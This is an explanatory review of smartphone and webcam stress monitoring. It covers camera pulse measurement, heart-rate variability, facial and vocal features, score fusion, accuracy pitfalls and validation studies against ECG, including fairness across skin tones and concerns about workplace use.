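# Stress monitoring by smartphone and webcam: accuracy, safety, consent and fairness in mental-health use

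## What phone and webcam stress monitoring is

Phone and webcam stress monitoring uses software to estimate how stressed a person is from ordinary video of their face, sometimes together with speech, on a device they already own. The software turns a recording into a score, which usually triggers an action, such as a prompt to take a break, an entry in a log or a notice to someone else.

One example is a small desktop program that the developer kevinl95 describes in *PulsePause*. Once an hour, it asks the user to check in, records five seconds of webcam video and estimates their heart rate from it. If the result suggests stress, the program prompts them to take a break. It uses remote photoplethysmography (rPPG, or "camera pulse"), which estimates the pulse from tiny colour changes in the skin. Five seconds of video covers about six heartbeats. In *When is rPPG physiologically valid for stress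 and workload monitoring?*, Nasser, Baslyman and Elferik (2026) reviewed 20 studies that infer stress or mental workload from the camera pulse, and they advise using recordings shorter than 60 seconds only for heart rate and coarse trends. A five-second check can therefore detect a fast pulse, which could come from climbing stairs rather than stress.

*Advancing the Understanding and Measurement of Workplace Stress in Remote Information Workers* (Morshed, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) followed 46 remote workers at a large technology company for four weeks. During the working day, software analyzed their faces through the webcam once a second. It logged facial action units (numbered codes for visible muscle movements, such as raising the inner brow), pulse and breathing, along with counts of emails, meetings and keystrokes. Roughly every hour, the workers received a prompt to rate their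 stress over the past half hour, from "not at all" to "extremely stressed". The researchers collected 4,747 ratings. They sent no alerts and tested only whether software could predict the ratings.

The score may go to someone other than the user. Nasser and colleagues list telehealth among the intended settings, where a clinician would receive it. Benoit (2026), in *AI revolution needed before a crisis in employee health*, urges employers to consider AI screening of their staff. According to The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026), patent records show that Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta are interested in data on how people feel at work, though patented technology may never become a product.

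### Demand, body and feeling

"Stress" can mean a demand on a person, such as an exam or a row with a colleague, the body's response to that demand, or the experience of feeling stressed. Researchers switch between these meanings. For example, *Alignment Between Heart Rate Variability From Fitness Trackers and Perceived Stress* (Martinez, Grover and colleagues, 2022) first defines stress as a perceived imbalance between demands and resources, then a few pages later as a physiological response to threat or surprise.

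Under stress, the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart without conscious effort, quickly raises the heart rate and tends to lower heart rate variability (HRV), the variation in the time between beats. The hormone cortisol rises more slowly and peaks 20 to 30 minutes after the stressor begins. A camera can pick up traces of only the fast response.

A demanding task can make people feel stressed without raising their heart rate. Andrews and Pruessner (2013), in *The Combined Propranolol/TSST Paradigm*, gave 30 healthy men either a placebo or propranolol, a beta-blocker that damps the heart's response to adrenaline. An hour later, all of them took a standard laboratory stress test, the Trier Social Stress Test (TSST). Each man gave a five-minute job pitch to a panel of judges, then counted down in thirteens from a four-digit number, starting again after every mistake. Heart rate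 rose in the placebo group but stayed flat in the propranolol group. Cortisol rose in both groups, and more on propranolol. Felt stress also rose in both, with no significant difference between them. A camera that measured pulse perfectly would have found nothing unusual in the 15 men on propranolol, even though they felt stressed.

With groups of only 15, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in how stressed people felt. However, *The association between self-reported stress and cardiovascular measures in daily life*, a 2021 review, also cites work in which researchers suppressed both the autonomic and the hormonal response during a social stress task, and people still reported feeling just as stressed.

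The opposite mismatch also occurs. In *Social and physiological stress elicit divergent psycho-physiological dynamics and motor cortex activation* (Koriakina, Lukov and colleagues, 2026), 15 students held a hand in water at 4 °C for three minutes. Their bodies reacted briefly, while their reported tension fell.

Andrews and Pruessner cite a review in which only 27% of 30 studies found a link between felt stress and cortisol, and 25% of 12 studies found one with heart and circulation measures. The reviewers thought there were too few studies, and wanted researchers to ask about feelings repeatedly instead of just before and after. Real differences between felt stress and the body's response probably also contribute to the gap. In *Biomarkers of stress across biological systems*, Weiss, Elrefaay and colleagues (2026) point out that the body can get used to a long-running stressor while the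 person still feels it keenly, and that coping skills can reduce the bodily response to a serious problem. In several experiments covered by *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm*, a 2015 review, social support calmed the body but did not lower reported stress. Martinez and colleagues found indirect evidence of the gap in daily life, where HRV from wristbands explained about 1% of the variation in felt stress across 657 workers.

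### What stress is not

Stress is not an illness, and some of it, called "eustress", is useful. Morshed and colleagues list a promotion or a successful presentation among its causes. According to *I'm So Stressed Out! Infographic*, from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), stress is generally a response to an external cause and goes away once the situation is resolved. Anxiety can occur with no current threat, and NIMH's *I'm So Stressed Out!* (2020) warns that persistent anxiety that interferes with life may raise the risk of an anxiety disorder or depression. A stress score covers minutes or hours, whereas a clinician diagnoses depression from symptoms lasting weeks.

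Software trained to recognise stress is not trained to detect suicidal thoughts, so a low stress score is no evidence that a person is safe. CHC, a Californian children's mental-health organisation, reprints a version of the fact sheet that tells anyone in immediate distress or thinking of self-harm to contact the 988 crisis line.

These states are easier to define separately than to tell apart in data. In Martinez and colleagues' study, ratings of stress and anxiety rose and fell together within the same person (a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The wristband measures that tracked stress also tracked anxiety, bad mood and good mood. This is only indirect evidence about cameras, but they measure pulse from the same heartbeats, so there is little reason to expect them to distinguish dread from excitement any better. Even Benoit, who argues for workplace screening,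 insists that it cannot establish whether someone has a disease or is fit for work.

### Scans and continuous monitoring

Some systems measure only when the user starts a scan, while others run in the background. GlowPulse, a cheap Mac app, does both. Its developer, Vlad, advertises a live heart rate in the menu bar and a separate 30-second stress check. PulsePause falls between the two because it triggers each measurement itself but prompts the user before the camera opens.

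The choice affects both the evidence and the user's privacy. A person who starts a scan can sit still, face the light and stop talking. But the scan covers only the moments when the person thinks to start one, and someone who is very stressed may well not. Passive monitoring can capture those stressful moments, but it has to use footage of everyday life, in which people turn away, chew, talk and leave the room. It therefore misses parts of the day, and its coverage (the share of attempted measurements that give a usable result) is incomplete.

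Morshed and colleagues filled missing values with each worker's own median, or with the whole group's median if the worker had fewer than three days of data. This is reasonable in a statistical analysis, but a product that did the same would give a stress score for an hour in which the camera recorded nothing. The software could instead abstain, giving no score when the signal is too poor, as Nasser and colleagues recommend.

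### Why people want it

The most obvious attraction is that users have nothing to buy, charge or wear. Vlad describes strapping on a watch every morning for one number, "meanwhile my Mac has a camera staring at me all day". In *FUSE*, a study of stress detection from face video, Gkikas, Kassiotis and colleagues (2026) note that people stop wearing wearables and that movement spoils the devices' signals. The benefit is real but limited, since a laptop camera can monitor its owner only at the desk.

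A camera might also reduce the reliance on memory. People answering questionnaires such as the Perceived Stress Scale have to look back over weeks, and *MUPA²S* (2026), another recent detection paper, cites recall bias and missed changes over time as reasons for passive measurement. But Morshed and colleagues' software still needed about three weeks of a worker's own hourly ratings before it predicted the following week reasonably well, and they concede that so many prompts can disrupt work.

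Another hoped-for benefit is earlier help, such as a prompt during a stressful hour or a referral before a long period of poor mental health. Benoit bases the argument for employers on this, and adds that employers who flag a need must also connect the worker to support. Earlier help is the most valuable of the promised benefits and the hardest to establish, because it depends on what people do after the alert, which accuracy figures don't measure.

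### What the software learns to reproduce

Developers train a detector to reproduce the stress labels attached to a set of recordings, so the meaning of its score depends on where those labels came from. A label can be based on the task a person was given, the person's own report or a body measurement. These correspond roughly to demand, feeling and bodily response.

Gkikas and colleagues recorded 58 adults, who each completed four neutral tasks, such as reading, and six stressful ones, including an interview that dwelt on negative personality traits and a colour-naming test with interference. They labelled every recording from a stressful task as "stress", regardless of how the person reacted. Heart rates and self-reports did shift in the expected direction across the group, but a group average doesn't show that each person was stressed, and some may have enjoyed the tasks. Tasks also differ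 in how much they make people talk and move, and Nasser and colleagues warn that a model may learn those differences and still score well. They note that a system can have measurement validity (the camera recovers the true pulse) without construct validity (the pulse, or anything else the model uses, reflects stress itself and not something that accompanies it).

Self-report comes closest to what most users mean by stress, but Weiss and colleagues note that people can play their stress down, misremember it or have little insight into their own state. People also use rating scales differently. Morshed and colleagues dropped three participants whose answers hardly varied and set a separate cut-off for each remaining worker, so that "low" and "high" ratings were about equal in number. "High stress" in their results therefore means high for that worker, and for a calm worker it could mean "slightly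 stressed".

Body measurements do not depend on a person's honesty or memory, but they can change for reasons other than stress. *The association between self-reported stress and cardiovascular measures in daily life* describes this as the method's critical weakness, because without the person's own account, nobody can be certain that a cardiovascular change reflects stress. For cortisol, Weiss and colleagues report that researchers have no agreed reference range for psychological stress, and that unusually low levels can be as much a sign of trouble as high ones.

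### Accuracy and the commoner answer

Developers judge a detector by how often its output matches the label, whichever label they use. In Martinez and colleagues' study, 691 of 14,695 ratings from daily life, or 4.7%, were "a lot" or "a great deal" of stress. At that rate, 1,000 ratings would include about 47 of high stress. The table uses those 1,000 ratings to compare an invented detector with a rule that never raises an alert.

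| | High stress (47) | Not high (953) |
|---|---|---|
| Detector: alert | 33 | 191 |
| Detector: no alert | 14 | 762 |
| "Never alert" rule: alert | 0 | 0 |
| "Never alert" rule: no alert | 47 | 953 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. The detector is right about 33 stressed cases and 762 unstressed cases out of 1,000, so its accuracy is 79.5%. The detection rate is the share of stressed cases that it flags, 33 of 47, or 70%. The false-alarm rate is the share of unstressed cases that it flags, 191 of 953, or 20%. The "never alert" rule has a higher accuracy than the detector, 95.3%, even though it detects no stressed cases.

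In a laboratory, researchers choose how many of the tasks are stressful, and that choice changes the accuracy a program must beat. Six of the ten tasks that Gkikas and colleagues classified were stressful, so a program that always answered "stress" would be right 60% of the time. They report a fairer measure, macro-averaged accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers on stressful recordings with the share on neutral ones. Any program that always gives the same answer scores 50% on this measure. Their best result was 69.44%, but it was the highest of seven settings tried on the same 12 people. The setting that had done best on a separate validation group scored 65.97%. Both scores are modestly better than guessing.

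Those 12 people contributed no training data, so this was a subject-independent test. Scores can be much lower in such tests, as Morshed and colleagues found. They report F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of alerts that are correct. Their full system scored 78% when ratings from the same worker could appear in both training and test data, but 46% on workers who were not in the training data. Always choosing the more common answer scored 37% and random guessing scored 48%, so the system did no better than random guessing on new workers.

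Part of the drop surely reflects real differences in how people show stress, but part may be an artefact. In the easier test, the best single input was the workers' answers about last night's sleep, at 72%, ahead of facial action units at 68% and the camera pulse at 63%. Workers gave those sleep answers once a day, so all the ratings from one day shared them. A model trained on some of a day's ratings could have used the sleep answers to match the rest without learning much about stress. Nasser and colleagues found an explicit subject-independent test in only 5 of their 20 studies. For the other 15, readers cannot tell how well the software would work on a new user.

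## How face video and speech become a stress score

A stress detector first turns a recording into measurements, such as pulse, muscle movements and vocal pitch. A trained model then converts those measurements into a score. Some systems do both steps in one neural network, which makes it harder to tell what the score depends on.

### From skin colour to a pulse wave

Each heartbeat sends a wave of blood through the skin of the face. Blood absorbs light, especially green light, so the skin darkens very slightly and the pulse is clearest in the green part of the picture. Most of what the camera records is unrelated to blood flow. Some light reflects off the surface of the skin as glare, and the sensor adds noise. Melanin also absorbs light, which weakens the signal in darker skin.

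Woelk, Garfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) to facilitate cardiac monitoring in naturalistic settings*, describe a complete procedure, which they tested on 77 people sitting in front of an ordinary webcam. Their software finds the face in every frame, cuts away the background, masks the eyes and mouth, and drops very dark pixels to remove glasses and facial hair. Using all the remaining skin gave better results than using small squares on the forehead and cheeks.

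The software then averages the skin's colour in each frame. The pulse is too faint to detect in a single pixel, but averaging thousands of pixels cancels out most of the random noise. At 30 frames a second, ten seconds of video become 300 rows of three numbers, one each for red, green and blue.

The next step combines the three colours into a single pulse wave. A widely used formula for this is POS, short for "plane orthogonal to skin", which McDuff and Blackford (2019), in *iPhys*, include in their free toolbox. POS works on short overlapping windows of 1.6 seconds. Within each window it divides every colour by its own average, so that red (R), green (G) and blue (B) all hover around 1. It then calculates:

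S₁ = G − B

S₂ = G + B − 2R

pulse = S₁ + (σ(S₁) / σ(S₂)) × S₂

σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much a signal varies within the window. The table shows how the formula treats three kinds of change, using invented numbers for a window in which glare causes most of the variation and σ(S₁)/σ(S₂) is one third.

| Change | R | G | B | S₁ | S₂ | Pulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The room dims by 2% | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
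| More glare on the skin | 1.010 | 1.020 | 1.030 | −0.010 | +0.030 | 0 |
| More blood in the skin | 0.9980 | 0.9950 | 0.9965 | −0.0015 | −0.0045 | −0.0030 |

When the room dims or the person leans away from a lamp, all three colours fall by the same proportion and both differences stay at zero. Glare is harder to remove because skin reflects more red light than blue, so the same amount of white glare raises blue by a larger percentage than red. This moves S₁ and S₂ in opposite directions, and the ratio scales them so that these changes cancel when the two are added. Extra blood moves S₁ and S₂ in the same direction, so the pulse remains in the sum.

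In real recordings, lighting and movement also change the colours the camera measures. If a laptop screen switches from a white document to a red picture, the red, green and blue signals change by different proportions, and part of that change appears in the pulse signal. Turning the head brings skin of a different colour into view.

Newer methods often build on POS. *CanonicalPhys* (2026) digitally turns the face to the front, applies POS to the forehead, and trains a neural network partly to match the result. A network trained this way may also learn some of POS's mistakes. *Adaptive Parameter Optimization for Robust Remote Photoplethysmography* (2025) replaces the fixed settings with ones chosen for each video, favouring those that give a clear rhythm and a steady heart rate. That makes sense for someone at rest, but it could penalise settings that capture the sudden rise in heart rate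 a stress detector needs to catch.

The combined signal still contains slow drifts and rapid flicker, so the software filters it. Woelk and colleagues kept only rhythms between 0.5 and 2.5 cycles a second, or 30 to 150 beats a minute. The filter cannot remove disturbances within that range, so nodding or chewing about once a second can produce a convincing false pulse. The cut-off frequencies also affect accuracy so much that McDuff and Blackford tried to standardise them across the methods in their toolbox. Otherwise, a method could seem better at recovering the pulse only because its filter was better tuned.

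### From pulse wave to beat timing

Heart rate can be calculated from the number of beats in a period, but heart rate variability requires the time of each beat, which is much harder to get from video. An ECG shows a sharp spike at every beat, whereas the pulse wave in the face is a smooth hump, so a little noise can shift its apparent peak. At 30 frames a second, the frames are also 33 milliseconds (ms) apart. Woelk and colleagues drew a smooth curve through the frames, with 330 points a second, so that a peak could fall between two frames. This gives finer timing but doesn't correct any distortion that noise has already caused in the wave.

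RMSSD (root mean square of successive differences), a common measure of heart-rate variability, is very sensitive to such errors. It is the square root of the average squared difference between consecutive beat intervals.

Suppose four successive intervals between heartbeats last 800, 820, 790 and 810 ms. The differences are +20, −30 and +20. Their squares are 400, 900 and 400, which average 567, and the square root of that average, the RMSSD, is about 24 ms. If the software places the middle beat one frame (33 ms) too late, the interval before it lengthens and the one after it shortens by that amount, giving 800, 853, 757 and 810 ms. The differences become +53, −96 and +53, and RMSSD almost triples to about 70 ms. The four intervals still add up to 3,220 ms, so heart rate stays at 74.5 beats a minute.

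Smaller errors have the same effect when there are many of them. If each beat time has an independent random error with a standard deviation of *e*, the average squared difference grows by 6*e*². When *e* is 10 ms, a true RMSSD of 24 ms would be measured as about 34 ms. Stress tends to lower RMSSD, so random timing errors can hide its effect. They could even reverse it if a stressed person fidgets and makes the timing worse.

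Smoothing the signal reduces this noise but can also erase real variation. Nasser and colleagues report that colour formulas such as POS often underestimate the fastest changes in heart rhythm. Another option is to track how fast the wave cycles from moment to moment instead of searching for peaks. When Woelk and colleagues switched to this approach, with a filter that adapts to each stretch of video, the average error in RMSSD fell from about 46 ms to 11 ms.

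The quality and length of the recording also limit what the software can recover. McDuff and Blackford warn that a low frame rate does the most harm to beat timing, and that the pulse signal weakens steadily as video compression increases. This matters for video calls, which compress heavily. Ghazzal, Hasan and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpreting heart rate variability in clinical context* that five-minute recordings give reliable RMSSD values, and that one or two minutes can be enough at rest.

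### What stress does to the heart's rhythm

Two sets of nerves adjust heart rate. The vagus nerve slows it and can act within a single beat. Sympathetic nerves speed it up, but their effect starts more slowly and lasts longer. At rest, the vagus nerve dominates. The heart speeds up slightly with each breath in and slows with each breath out, and this rhythm accounts for much of the quick variation that RMSSD measures.

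Stress usually reduces vagal activity and increases sympathetic activity. Both changes raise the heart rate. The drop in vagal activity also lowers RMSSD, a measure of variation from one beat to the next, because the vagus produces most of that variation.

Many people do not follow this pattern. In *Resting HRV predicts cardiac vagal control during stress, not psychological distress*, Csigai, Sparrow and colleagues (2026) recorded ECGs from 85 healthy young adults during a virtual-reality version of the Trier Social Stress Test. Heart rate rose in 96.5% of them, but RMSSD fell in only 61.9%. The researchers suggest that in some people the sympathetic nerves sped up the heart while vagal activity stayed level, and that in others both became more active. They conclude that a change in heart-rate variability is not a reliable marker of stress, and that heart rate alone is adequate for comparing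 groups.

Nasser and colleagues see more value in heart rate variability. They cite a meta-analysis in which RMSSD, a measure of variability, fell specifically under psychological stress, while heart rate rose under both psychological and physical load. In one camera study they reviewed, a classifier was right 60% of the time with heart rate alone and 85% with variability and breathing rate. The two positions are compatible because heart rate responds in almost everyone but for many reasons, while variability may add information on average and still mislead for a particular person.

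The effect can also be small. In *Development and validation of the socio-evaluative N-back task*, an experiment on memory under social stress, RMSSD was about 3.5 ms lower in the stressful condition, against a baseline of about 53 ms in the statistical model. Woelk and colleagues' best camera method was off by 11 ms on average. An error that large would probably hide a 3.5 ms shift in a single scan of one person, though averaging over many people and recordings can still reveal it.

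Other things besides stress and exercise can produce a fast, regular pulse. Ghazzal and colleagues describe experiments in which short sleep raised heart rate and lowered several measures of its variability. They also list illness, medicines, diet and substance use as influences, and emphasize that quite different bodily states can produce identical values. Caffeine and nicotine can also affect the pulse, so Csigai and colleagues asked their volunteers to avoid both on the morning of the test. Users would have to report all of these influences to a phone or laptop, because none can be identified from the pulse.

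Long-term strain may also make stress harder to detect. *Association Between Phasic Vagal‐Mediated Heart Rate Variability and Momentary Exhaustion* offers indirect evidence from heart recordings in daily life. After adjusting for caffeine, nicotine, alcohol and movement, the researchers found that RMSSD fell as people felt more stressed, but only in those with low chronic exhaustion. They found no significant link in highly exhausted people. The analysis was exploratory, but if the result holds up, a detector that relies on RMSSD would work worst for people who are already worn out, and they are among those it is most important for a well-being tool to reach.

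### Facial movement, gaze and head position

Software can also follow points around the eyes, brows and mouth in the video and estimate the strength of each facial action unit. Action unit 4, for example, is a lowered brow, 12 is the lip corners pulled up in a smile, and 45 is a blink.

Kassiotis, Gkikas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable graph attention network for stress recognition (StressGAT) via differential action units*, show how to turn a stream of these estimates into something a model can classify. They used two-minute recordings of 58 adults during neutral and stressful tasks. Software estimated 17 action units in every frame. They split each recording into twelve 10-second segments and calculated each unit's average and standard deviation per segment. These two measures distinguish a muscle that stayed tense (high average, little variation) from one that moved briefly (low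 average, a lot of variation). The model compared each segment with earlier ones and learned how much weight to give each.

The researchers found two broad patterns in the facial action units that the model relied on. In 43 people, these were mostly lowered brows, tightened eyelids, wrinkled noses and open mouths. In the other 15, they were dimpling, tight lips and blinking, which the researchers interpret as an effort to hold emotion in. This interpretation needs some caution because they inferred the effort from the muscle movements themselves, and their description of the second group includes lip pressing (action unit 24), which is not among the 17 units they list as inputs. The open mouths in the larger group may also partly reflect talking, since the interview and the colour-naming test both involve speech, though some of the neutral tasks did too.

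The model missed stress mainly in people whose faces hardly moved. Some of its false alarms came from heavy brow ridges, which looked like lowered brows. Others came from people who, the researchers suspect, were already nervous about the experiment during the tasks labeled neutral, so the model may have correctly detected stress.

Many systems also measure gaze direction and head position. A worried person might look away from an interviewer or sit unusually still, but these measures depend heavily on the setting. For example, someone with a second monitor often looks away from the camera. Head position is more dependable as a quality check, because the pulse and the action units both become harder to measure as the face turns away.

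### Voice

Stress can plausibly change speech in several ways. Tense muscles in the larynx stretch the vocal folds and tend to raise pitch. Quick, shallow breathing leaves less air for each phrase, which can affect loudness and where the speaker pauses. A demanding task leaves less attention for planning sentences, so the speaker may hesitate more.

Shelke, Sneh and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Few-Shot Learning for Audio-Visual Stress Detection*, calculated 30 features for every second of speech. They fall into a few families:

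- **Pitch and loudness:** how fast the vocal folds vibrate, and how much energy the sound carries.
- **Timing:** the speaking rate and the rate of pauses.
- **Voice quality:** the balance between regular vibration and noise, which is lower in a hoarse or breathy voice.
- **Spectral features:** how the sound's energy is spread between low and high frequencies. Thirteen of the 30 features are "mel-frequency cepstral coefficients", a compact description of that spread on a scale close to human hearing.

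Loudness, hoarseness and pitch also change for reasons unrelated to stress. People raise their voices in a noisy café, a cold makes them hoarse, and moving closer to the microphone increases the recorded loudness. Excitement can raise pitch, just as fear can.

Other systems use learned speech representations instead of a hand-picked list of features. Developers first train a large neural network on many hours of unlabelled speech, for instance by hiding short stretches of sound and having the network predict them. The network learns to represent any moment of speech as hundreds of numbers, and developers can then train a stress classifier on those numbers using a much smaller set of labelled recordings. The numbers can capture patterns that nobody thought to measure. They also carry information about the speaker's identity, accent and words, so the classifier may respond to who is talking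 or what they are talking about rather than to stress.

### Combining the streams into one score

Shelke and colleagues combined sound and video before passing them to a neural network, an approach known as early fusion. For every second, they placed the 30 voice features beside 37 face features, including action units, gaze and head position, so two minutes of recording became a table of 120 rows and 67 columns. The network processed the table forwards and backwards, condensed it, and produced a number between 0 and 1. Early fusion lets the model learn combinations, such as a rising pitch together with a tightening jaw. Because the network also works backwards, it needs the whole recording before it can give a score. Kassiotis and colleagues' model uses only the current and earlier segments, which makes it better suited to live use.

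The main alternative, late fusion, trains a separate model for each stream and combines their scores at the end, for example by averaging them. It is less able to learn how the streams interact, but it handles missing data more easily. If the user says nothing for ten minutes, the system can leave out the voice score. An early-fusion system has to fill the empty columns, and the model may treat the filler values as evidence of how stressed the user is.

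Combining the streams helps most when they fail for different reasons. For instance, the camera may still detect a fast pulse when a person's face is still. But talking affects all the streams at once. It moves the mouth, disturbs the colour signal and changes breathing, so several measurements can agree without any of them reflecting stress.

A final score of 0.7 means, at best, a 70% probability that a similar recording would be labelled "stressed", and only if the developers have checked the scores against how often that label actually occurs. It does not mean that the person is 70% stressed, and it does not measure severity if the training labels were only "stressed" and "not stressed". Most products apply a cut-off to the score and show the user a word or a colour.

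### Comparing people with themselves

Resting measurements differ so much between people that a single cut-off makes little sense. In Csigai and colleagues' sample, resting RMSSD ranged from about 9 to 95 ms. A reading of 40 ms would be a steep drop for someone who rests near 95 ms, but well above normal for someone who rests near 9 ms.

Developers therefore often record a baseline for each person and score the change from it. A common method subtracts the person's usual value from the new reading and divides the result by their usual variation. If someone's resting heart rate averages 62 beats a minute with a standard deviation of 4, a reading of 74 is three standard deviations above their average. For someone who averages 76, the same reading is normal. Kassiotis and colleagues apply a similar method to faces by comparing each person's action units with those in the same person's neutral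 recordings. This should reduce the false alarms from heavy brows, although their results show that it did not eliminate them.

The baseline has to come from a calm period, but outside a laboratory nobody knows for certain when a person is calm. If someone sets up an app during a miserable month, the app may treat that month's readings as normal. Heart rhythm also varies with the time of day, and the colour signal varies with the camera and the light, so a baseline recorded on a bright morning may not suit a dim evening. Ghazzal and colleagues recommend repeated measurements because a single one mostly reflects the person's state at that moment.

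Subtraction doesn't make people fully comparable either. Csigai and colleagues found that people with a higher resting RMSSD had larger changes during the stress tasks. An RMSSD that starts at 15 ms can't fall far, however stressed the person becomes, so the same 10 ms drop can mean different things in two people.

Baselines can also make a system look more accurate in testing than it would be in use, because researchers know which recordings are neutral, while a product has to infer it. Researchers also need to compare each neutral recording with a different neutral recording from the same person, because comparing it with itself would give a difference of zero on every measure and so identify it as neutral.

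### Why a perfect pulse reading would not be enough

A webcam that timed heartbeats as exactly as an ECG would have full measurement validity, but its stress score could still lack construct validity. Stress usually raises the heart rate, but the chance that a raised heart rate indicates stress depends on how often the person's heart speeds up for other reasons.

Csigai and colleagues' results show that the problem persists even with excellent equipment. They used an ECG, and more than a third of people still showed no fall in RMSSD during a procedure designed to cause stress. Shelke and colleagues cite earlier tests across several datasets, in which models trained on heart and skin recordings detected high arousal in general rather than stress specifically.

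Talking disturbs the video, a measurement problem that a better camera or algorithm might solve. It also changes breathing, which changes the heart's rhythm. In Csigai and colleagues' study, people breathed more slowly during the speech and the spoken arithmetic than during the quiet periods. Part of any difference in heart rate variability between task and rest could therefore come from speaking aloud rather than stress, even with a perfect sensor.

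Nasser and colleagues recommend that researchers compare the camera's readings with a trusted heart recording, and separately test whether the stress classification still works after accounting for speech, movement and lighting. A simple way to do the second check would be to have people read a dull text aloud in the calm condition, so that it involves as much talking as the stressful one.

Another way is to give everyone the same task and ask how they felt. Shelke and colleagues recorded 128 students giving a two-minute speech that they expected to be evaluated, then used a questionnaire to label 66 of them as stressed. Because every student spoke, the system could not identify stress just by detecting speech. It was right about 60% of the time, compared with 52% for always answering "stressed". Having very few training examples probably limited its accuracy. The labels are also uncertain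 because the researchers adapted them from a questionnaire that, according to Csigai and colleagues, covers the past week in its full version. Some students labelled "stressed" may have had a bad week but given the speech calmly.

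## Checks of the camera pulse against heart recordings

The most direct way to check a camera pulse is to film someone's face while an ECG records their heart, then compare the two. Most such studies have tested only average heart rate, not the heart rate variability that many stress detectors rely on.

### A home study recreated in a laboratory

Woelk and colleagues wanted to know how well the method would work in online experiments that people complete at home. They used an ordinary webcam, an online survey tool and normal ceiling lights, but brought the volunteers into a laboratory so that they could record an ECG at the same time. The final dataset has 2,436 videos, each 16 to 56 seconds long, of 77 people with an average age of 24. The researchers excluded another 20 volunteers because their ECGs were too noisy to check the camera pulse against.

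Switching from peak-finding to the best of the four methods described earlier cut the average error in RMSSD, a measure of heart-rate variability (HRV), from 45.64 to 11.02 ms. It cut the heart-rate error only from 2.09 to 1.67 beats a minute. A claim that an app measures "HRV by webcam" therefore means little unless the developer also gives the error.

The RMSSD figures come from 678 of the videos, covering 76 people. The researchers left out the 16-second clips, which were too short, and the videos filmed with the ceiling lights off. The 11 ms error was therefore measured on people sitting still in good light.

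### How wrong a single reading can be

An average error doesn't show how large the worst errors are, so researchers also calculate limits of agreement, the range that should contain 95% of the differences between two instruments' readings. For RMSSD, the best method's limits were −23.65 to 31.00 ms. When the ECG reading is 40 ms, about 95% of camera readings should therefore fall between about 16 and 71 ms.

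*Robust Heart Rate Variability Measurement from Facial Videos* (Odinaev, Wong and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual range of RMSSD in short recordings as 19 to 75 ms. The camera's limits of agreement span almost the same width as that range, so one reading can barely distinguish a low RMSSD from a high one. Agreement was much better for heart rate, with limits of −5.39 to 6.28 beats a minute, so a true rate of 70 would usually read as 65 to 76.

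When Woelk and colleagues averaged about nine recordings per person, the RMSSD error fell only from 11.02 to 9.02 ms. Purely random errors would have shrunk to about a third, so much of the error must be a steady offset that differs from person to person.

A steady offset matters less to a stress detector that compares each person with their own baseline, because subtracting the baseline cancels it. Both scans still contribute the rest of their error to the measured change. Assuming normally distributed errors, a rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% range of about ±24 ms for a measured change, far wider than the 3.5 ms drop in the social-stress memory experiment.

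### A difference that only the ECG found

The researchers also tested whether the camera could detect differences between groups. Women's RMSSD averaged 11.2 ms higher than men's on the ECG, but the camera showed a difference of 1.4 ms, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Woelk and colleagues suggest that the sex difference in the ECG data may be a chance finding, since earlier studies of short recordings found none. But even a chance difference between these men and women should have appeared in both the ECG and the camera data, because the two instruments recorded the same hearts at the same time.

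The camera nevertheless passed the researchers' test of equivalence with the ECG. They had set the margin at 15 ms, so a method could miss an 11 ms difference entirely and still pass. That margin is too wide for measuring stress, which can change RMSSD by much less than 15 ms.

The camera may still detect stress even though it missed the sex difference, because a stress study can compare each person with themselves. Comparing men with women means comparing different people, each with their own offset. Still, the result shows that a small average error does not guarantee that the processing preserves real differences.

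The camera did better at following heart rate over a few seconds. In one task, volunteers read a word telling them what kind of picture would come next (an object, an injury or an erotic scene) and then waited for it. The ECG, averaged over 77 people with 18 trials each, showed the heart slowing, recovering briefly and slowing again. The camera showed the same pattern and missed only a very small extra effect of the injury pictures.

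Woelk and colleagues conclude that camera measurements of heart rate variability are good enough for large, carefully run group studies, but that only average heart rate should be trusted for an individual. This limit applies to stress apps because they give scores to individuals.

### Movement, light, face coverings and skin tone

To find out what degrades the camera signal, the researchers compared the heart-rate curves from the camera and the ECG, allowing for small delays between them. The mismatch grew by about a third for each standard deviation of extra movement. It also grew when people's hands were in view, and shrank with brighter light and longer recordings.

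Glasses, facial hair, long fringes and accessories had no significant effect, probably in part because the software discards many of those pixels before measuring anything. This result may not hold for surgical masks, which hide much of the skin that the software needs.

The mismatch was larger for darker skin, mainly in poor light. The researchers used the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from 1 for very fair skin to 6 for the darkest. They estimated that the mismatch was 2.25 beats a minute greater for type 5 than for type 1 on dimly lit faces, but only 0.21 greater on brighter faces. They suggest that software could reject videos that are too dark, which might make accuracy more equal across skin types. They had no participants with type 6 skin, so they could not test whether good light would be enough for them.

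Everyone in the study was told to face the camera and limit their movement. Woelk and colleagues cite an earlier trial of their best method on 16 people, in which the RMSSD error was 4 to 5 ms while people read or watched videos but 14 ms while they talked. Many stress tests require people to speak, so the measurement may become less accurate when the stress begins.

### Agreement in studies from 2022 to 2024

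A modest average error also doesn't show that a method can tell people with high RMSSD from people with low RMSSD, because a method that gave everyone nearly the same value could have one too. Correlation is a better guide to this because it measures how closely the camera's readings rise and fall with the reference.

Three older comparisons reported correlations for heart rate variability. They do not show how well the best current software performs, but together they show how much the correlation depends on the measure. SDNN, the second measure in the table, is the standard deviation of all the beat intervals in a recording.

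| Study | Reference | Heart rate | SDNN | RMSSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odinaev's group, 2022, cited by Nasser and colleagues | Finger pulse sensor | not given | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Odinaev and colleagues, 2023 | Finger pulse sensor | not given | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | ECG | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The 2022 study used the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. In both studies by Odinaev's group, SDNN from the camera matched the heart recordings much better than RMSSD did. This is partly because random timing errors add three times as much to the square of RMSSD as to the square of SDNN. SDNN also includes slow changes in heart rate, which a camera can follow without timing each beat exactly. Unfortunately, RMSSD is more closely tied to the vagus nerve.

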